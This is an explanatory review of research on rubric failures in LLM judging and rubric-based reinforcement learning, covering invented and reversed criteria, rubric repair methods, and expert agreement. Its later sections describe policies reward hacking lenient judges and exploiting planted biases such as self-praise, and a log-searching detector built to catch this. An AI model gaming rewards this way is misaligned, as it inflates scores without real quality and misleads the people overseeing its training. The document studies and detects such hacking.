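People write rubrics to capture how one set of texts differs from another, which responses readers prefer, or what a task requires. A rubric can succeed at one of these aims and fail at another. In the medical example, the heading "How sure are you?" identifies expert answers but has nothing to do with good care, while asking about pregnancy can be essential although few experts do it. Researchers have documented failures at all three aims, some visible before training and others only after a policy had learned to exploit them.

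### Rubrics that scored experts below models

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, wanted rubrics that capture how expert academic writing differs from a model's imitation of it. They removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from a published paper and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. The published section served as the expert version.

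Without a rubric, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Rubrics made this worse, and when GPT-5.6 wrote the prompt for generating them, the model's version scored higher every time.

These rubrics were long checklists of the claims, methods and results that a section should convey. The models' sections met many of the criteria because they restated material from all over the paper. The experts' sections lost points because the experts had deliberately left most of that material out. Each criterion named something in the paper, but together the criteria rewarded including as much of the paper as possible over writing a good abstract.

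To fix this, Li and colleagues repeatedly revised the prompt that generates the rubrics:

1. The prompt produces a rubric for each missing section, based on the rest of the paper.
2. A judge model scores the expert's version and the model's version with that rubric.
3. Another model, the optimiser, receives the prompt, the average gap between the two scores and the cases where the expert lost. It rewrites the prompt to widen the gap.

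The prompt has a maximum length, so the optimiser can't just keep adding criteria. It used eight papers for the revisions and another five for validation, with four sections from each. On the validation papers, the experts started 4.2 points behind the model. They moved ahead in the fourth round, and their lead peaked at 2.76 points in the fifth. Their average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the model's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

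The size of the lead is uncertain. The last two averages differ by only 2.3 points, so they probably come from a different round than the peak, and choosing the best of seven rounds on five papers inflates the result. In a separate comparison on validation papers, the experts led by 1.35 points with the same judge and by 1.79 with GPT-5.6, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single judge.

### Does a wider gap mean a better rubric?

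If the model used more dashes than the experts, the criterion "avoids dashes" would widen the gap between their scores without measuring quality. Li and colleagues instructed the optimiser to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", but nothing enforces this instruction.

Comparing texts by the same kind of author is a better check, because authorship then can't explain the difference in scores. Two results come close to this, and both suggest that the rubrics capture some real quality. The first groups papers by how well people had written them. The experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for well-written papers, 0.95 for average ones and 0.37 for poorly written ones. Since even the poorly written sections outscored GPT-5.6's, either GPT-5.6 is worse at this task than weak human writers, or part of the score reflects who wrote the text.

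For the second result, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 27B with the learned rubrics as its reward. They then compared its sections on their own papers with the untrained model's, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model's by 16 to 2. They knew their papers well, but they also knew what kind of writing the rubrics reward, so a comparison by independent readers would have been more convincing.

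Later rounds of training show how much a rubric depends on the model it was contrasted with. After the first round, the trained model scored 11.0 on the first rubrics, on a scale where the experts' sections score 10. Li and colleagues then learned a second set of rubrics by contrasting the experts with this trained model. The trained model scored 7.0 on the second set, while the untrained model scored 10.4, so training had made the model worse in ways the first rubrics didn't measure. Further training with both sets raised its score on the second set back to 10.4.

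Eight of the ten models in the final comparison scored above the experts on the second set, including GPT-5.6 with 11.5. Those rubrics probably describe particular faults that the model had after its first round of training and that most other models don't share. If they measured expert quality in general, it would be strange for so many models to outscore the experts.

A rubric for story writing also failed to penalise long sentences. Training raised the model's rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, but its average sentence grew from 13 words to 27, while the professional authors averaged 17. The model also used semicolons 1.6 times as often as they did. Adding a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths and punctuation brought the average down to 20 words and left the rubric score at 8.2, so the rubric apparently hadn't been rewarding long sentences.

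### Criteria that the task never required

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can work out what a task requires. They collected 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences, keeping mainly hard cases, such as those where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria for each instruction without seeing the responses.

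A judge then chose between the two responses with no rubric, with a model-written rubric, or with the experts' rubric. The table shows, for four of the seven judges, how often each chose the response that people preferred.

| Judge | No rubric | Model-written rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
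| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The paper reports a 27-point gap between model-written and human rubrics, ranging from 22 to 28 points across the seven judges. The judges' reading ability can't explain the gap, because people also did worse with model-written rubrics. On 100 of the pairs, two people made the right choice 92% of the time with the experts' rubrics but only 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Generating more rubrics didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32.

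One instruction was to write Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB format and can "handle all the cases". This is unrealistic, so the experts' rubric required a response to acknowledge that, state which cases it covers and include code for those. The model-written rubric treated "all cases" as a strict requirement. It also required specific software libraries and a programming pattern, none of which the user had mentioned. Under this rubric, the judge accepted a partial converter presented as complete and rejected a response that explained its limits.

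The reversals were most consistent on safety. Judges chose correctly in only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs with model-written rubrics, but in 89% to 95% with the experts' rubrics. Random guessing would give 50%. In one published example, the model had turned the details of an inappropriate request into criteria, so a refusal failed nearly all of them.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the model-written criteria with the experts'. *Rubric recall* is the share of the experts' criteria that the model-written rubric also contains. The *hallucination rate* is the share of the model's criteria that match none of the experts'. Suppose the experts list five criteria and the model lists ten. If three of the model's criteria match two of the experts', recall is 40% (two of five) and the hallucination rate is 70% (seven of ten). Across five methods of generating rubrics, recall ranged from 26% to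 54% and the hallucination rate from 54% to 76%.

"Hallucination" is a harsh name for this, because it includes sensible criteria that the experts left out and criteria that are merely broader than theirs. In a separate analysis, a language model rated how necessary each criterion was for its instruction. It gave the lowest rating, for irrelevant or invented criteria, to 18% of model-written criteria and 10% of human-written ones. Models seem to invent requirements more often than experts, but probably much less often than the hallucination rates suggest.

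RubricBench's human rubrics come from the instructions alone, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a rubric faithfully describes a dataset. If the medical group wrote a rubric from its two corpora, the rubric could accurately describe the experts' habits and still score badly on a test like RubricBench.

### Splitting and filtering the criteria

A rubric can make a judge less accurate. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, which covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o's rubrics were meant to identify the better response in each pair. The model chose correctly in 55.6% of pairs without a rubric, but in only 42.9% when it first wrote one from the question alone. A score below 50% suggests that some criteria favoured the worse response, though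 counting ties as errors could also push the score that low.

Their repair starts by giving GPT-4o eight sample responses to the question as it writes the rubric. It then repeats three operations:

- **Splitting:** If more than two of the eight responses meet a criterion, GPT-4o replaces it with narrower ones. For a medical question, "gives safe advice" might become "states the maximum daily dose" and "warns against taking it with alcohol".
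- **Filtering for direction:** The system drops a criterion if it favours responses by the weak model Llama 3 8B over responses by GPT-4o.
- **Filtering for repetition:** A language model removes criteria that largely repeat others.

The process stops after 15 rejected proposals. The average rubric grows from about 7 criteria to 20.

The last step sets the weights, because several criteria may measure nearly the same thing. Shen and colleagues derived a limit on the probability of a wrong verdict, which in simplified form is

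P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ · (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

where w holds the weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points to the better response, and Σ describes how much the criteria's errors vary and overlap. The limit assumes that every criterion points in the right direction at least slightly. The larger the fraction in the exponent, the lower the limit. Ten equally good criteria with independent errors make it ten times as large as one criterion does. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria make it only 100/55 ≈ 1.8 times as large. The system therefore gives less weight to criteria that overlap, which it can do without knowing which responses are better.

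| Rubric for GPT-4o | JudgeBench | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the question alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written with sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| After splitting and filtering, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| After splitting and filtering, adjusted weights | 73.3% | 73.7% |

On JudgeBench, the sample responses alone account for 24 of the 30 points gained over rubrics written from just the question. On PPE, a larger set of human preferences, only the rubrics that had also been split and filtered did better than using no rubric.

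The quality of the samples also matters. JudgeBench accuracy fell from 73.3% to 60.3% when the samples came from GPT-4o and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The filter for direction could also cause errors because it assumes that the stronger model's responses are better in every respect. If GPT-4o gave medical advice too confidently and Llama hedged more, the filter would drop a useful criterion about admitting uncertainty.

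### How closely current rubrics match experts'

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) built on this approach and measured how well generated rubrics reproduce experts' assessments. Their system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's responses from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes misleading ones. To test a rubric, they scored eight new responses to the same task with both the generated rubric and an expert's, then compared the rankings.

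The new system's average rank correlation was 0.428 across four benchmarks, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The method of Shen and colleagues came second with 0.393. At a correlation of 0.43, two rubrics agree on which of two responses is better about 65% of the time. On RubricBench, the new system's choices matched people's preferences in 59.8% of pairs, even after Tkachenko and colleagues excluded pairs with similar scores. The system does better than other automatic methods but is still a weak substitute for an expert's rubric.

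In the first round, the largest gain came from a step that looks for faults. A model deliberately writes a poor response that the current rubric might not penalise. A reviewer model that hasn't seen the rubric then lists the response's defects, which become new criteria. This raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. Checking whether the rubric covered everything in the prompt did not change the average.

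The experts' rubrics are an imperfect standard too. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in the medical benchmark HealthBench don't score highly under its expert rubrics. So the criteria experts list can differ from what they do when they answer. For the medical group, a rubric derived from expert answers would differ from one written by experts, and a rubric that closely matched one might match the other poorly.

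### Credit for criteria that the response doesn't meet

A bad reward during training can come from the rubric or from the judge that applies it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, designed an experiment to separate these causes. *Reward hacking* means raising the reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, and each question had its own rubric. The judge during training was either GPT-4o-mini, which often made mistakes, or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results but didn't affect training.

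Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the policy had just started to meet according to the training judge. They then calculated

wrong new credits = weight of new credits that all three checkers reject / weight of all new credits

The unanimous vote makes this a cautious estimate, as long as the checkers don't share a mistake.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
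|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the score from the three checkers levelled off. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. On HealthBench, which has its own rubrics, the policy peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

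Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, though GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. In 36% of the wrong credits, the judge accepted a response that met only part of a criterion. For example, if the criterion was "states how certain the advice is and explains why", the judge might accept a response that said "probably" without giving a reason. In 35%, it credited something that the response only implied or didn't support as required. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

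Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need the expensive checkers. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those answers fell when the rubric was removed. This drop shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric unprompted. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the drop stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of when the checkers' score peaked. But the measure tracks how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is good.

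### A better judge with the same incomplete rubric

The researchers then compared the original policy with the one trained on medical questions under GPT-OSS-120B. The three checkers judged each pair of answers both with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

They also rated the answers without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02. The trained model's answers were much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

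The rubrics' weighting may explain why. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% went to criteria about accuracy or things to avoid. During training, the share of "contains" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This is a correlation, and Mahmoud and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing the weights would solve the problem.

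A second rubric-based benchmark may not reveal the problem. The same trained model's HealthBench score kept rising until the end of training, but HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to "contains" criteria, so it shares much of the imbalance.

Judges without a rubric can also be wrong. Those used by Li and colleagues mostly preferred a model's writing to an expert's. The disagreement in the medical experiment therefore proves only that at least one of the two ways of judging was misleading. The case against the rubric is still fairly strong, because language models tend to favour long answers and here they preferred the shorter ones. Ratings from doctors would settle the question better.

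### Planting a bias to see when training finds it

Ordinary training makes it hard to study how a policy discovers a judge's weakness, because nobody knows the judge's full set of biases or the true quality of each response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known bias. Their testbed, CHERRL, calculates

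reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The rubric score alone serves as the measure of quality, although the judge that produces it may have biases of its own. The policy, Qwen3 4B, receives only the total.

They tried four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, a fixed format and self-praise) on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. In six of the eight combinations, the policy learned to exploit the feature, and the total reward kept rising while the rubric score fell or stopped improving. Self-praise did the most damage on HealthBench, where the model scored 36.1, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

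The researchers dated the start of the hacking to the step when both a clear gap between the total reward and the rubric score and frequent use of the feature among high-scoring responses had appeared. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in responses that did well on the task.

| Dataset | Planted bias | Early odds ratio | Hacking began at step | Detector's estimate |
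|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| VerInstruct | Fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

Within each dataset, the policy learned to exploit a bias sooner when the feature already tended to accompany good responses. A plausible reason is that ordinary training made the feature more common before the bonus had much effect. If this holds more widely, a policy will first exploit superficial criteria that correlate with quality, but six runs of one small model are limited evidence. The two combinations without hacking aren't necessarily safe, because the policy rarely produced those features by chance and might have learned to exploit them with more training.

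The last column shows the results of a detector, a language model that searches the training logs with analysis tools. It receives the prompts, responses, total scores and rubrics, but no information about the planted bias. It compares early with late responses, guesses which feature the policy has begun to exploit, and checks the guess by counting how often that feature appears. It also narrows down when the change began.

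The detector's best version found the hacking in all six runs. It was off by 20 steps on average, with by far the largest error on the fixed format. Two simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, each missed the hacking in three runs. All six runs contained hacking, so these results don't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm.

### Five kinds of error

The rubrics in these studies failed in five ways, and each needs a different test. Errors by the judge are a separate problem, because a judge can misapply even a perfect rubric.

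| Error | Reported case | Test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented: nothing in the source supports the criterion | The SQL rubric demanded software libraries that the user hadn't mentioned | Have someone point to the words in the instruction that require it or, for a description of a dataset, count how often held-out texts meet it |
| Reversed: the criterion favours the wrong side | Safety rubrics rewarded the harmful details that a request asked for | Score pairs whose better response is known, and look for accuracy below 50% |
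| Overgeneral: the criterion applies where it shouldn't | Checklists for a whole paper penalised abstracts that left things out | Check expert texts of each type separately, and look for types that usually fail |
| Superficial: the criterion rewards a sign of quality instead of quality | Without a length limit, models wrote sections two or three times as long as the experts' and scored higher | Add or remove only that sign, and compare the effect on the score with that of a neutral rewrite |
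| Incomplete: the rubric omits something important | Medical rubrics gave less than 9% of their weight to accuracy and things to avoid | Compare the original and trained models' responses without the rubric, preferably with expert readers |

These errors can overlap. The checklists for academic papers were too general, and they also reversed the ranking because models follow checklists more readily than experts do. Testing the checklists on known pairs would reveal a problem, and checking each type of section would show what to change.

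The medical group could run the first four tests before training. Some omissions can also be found then, for instance by using deliberately poor answers like those in Rubricon, but others have no visible effect until a policy exploits them. For example, if neither the experts nor the original model ever gave invented statistics, a rubric without a criterion against them would rank every existing answer correctly. During training, a policy could then learn that "90% of patients recover within a week" earns credit for stating certainty, whether or not the figure is true. The group would therefore need to repeat the last test on new responses throughout training.
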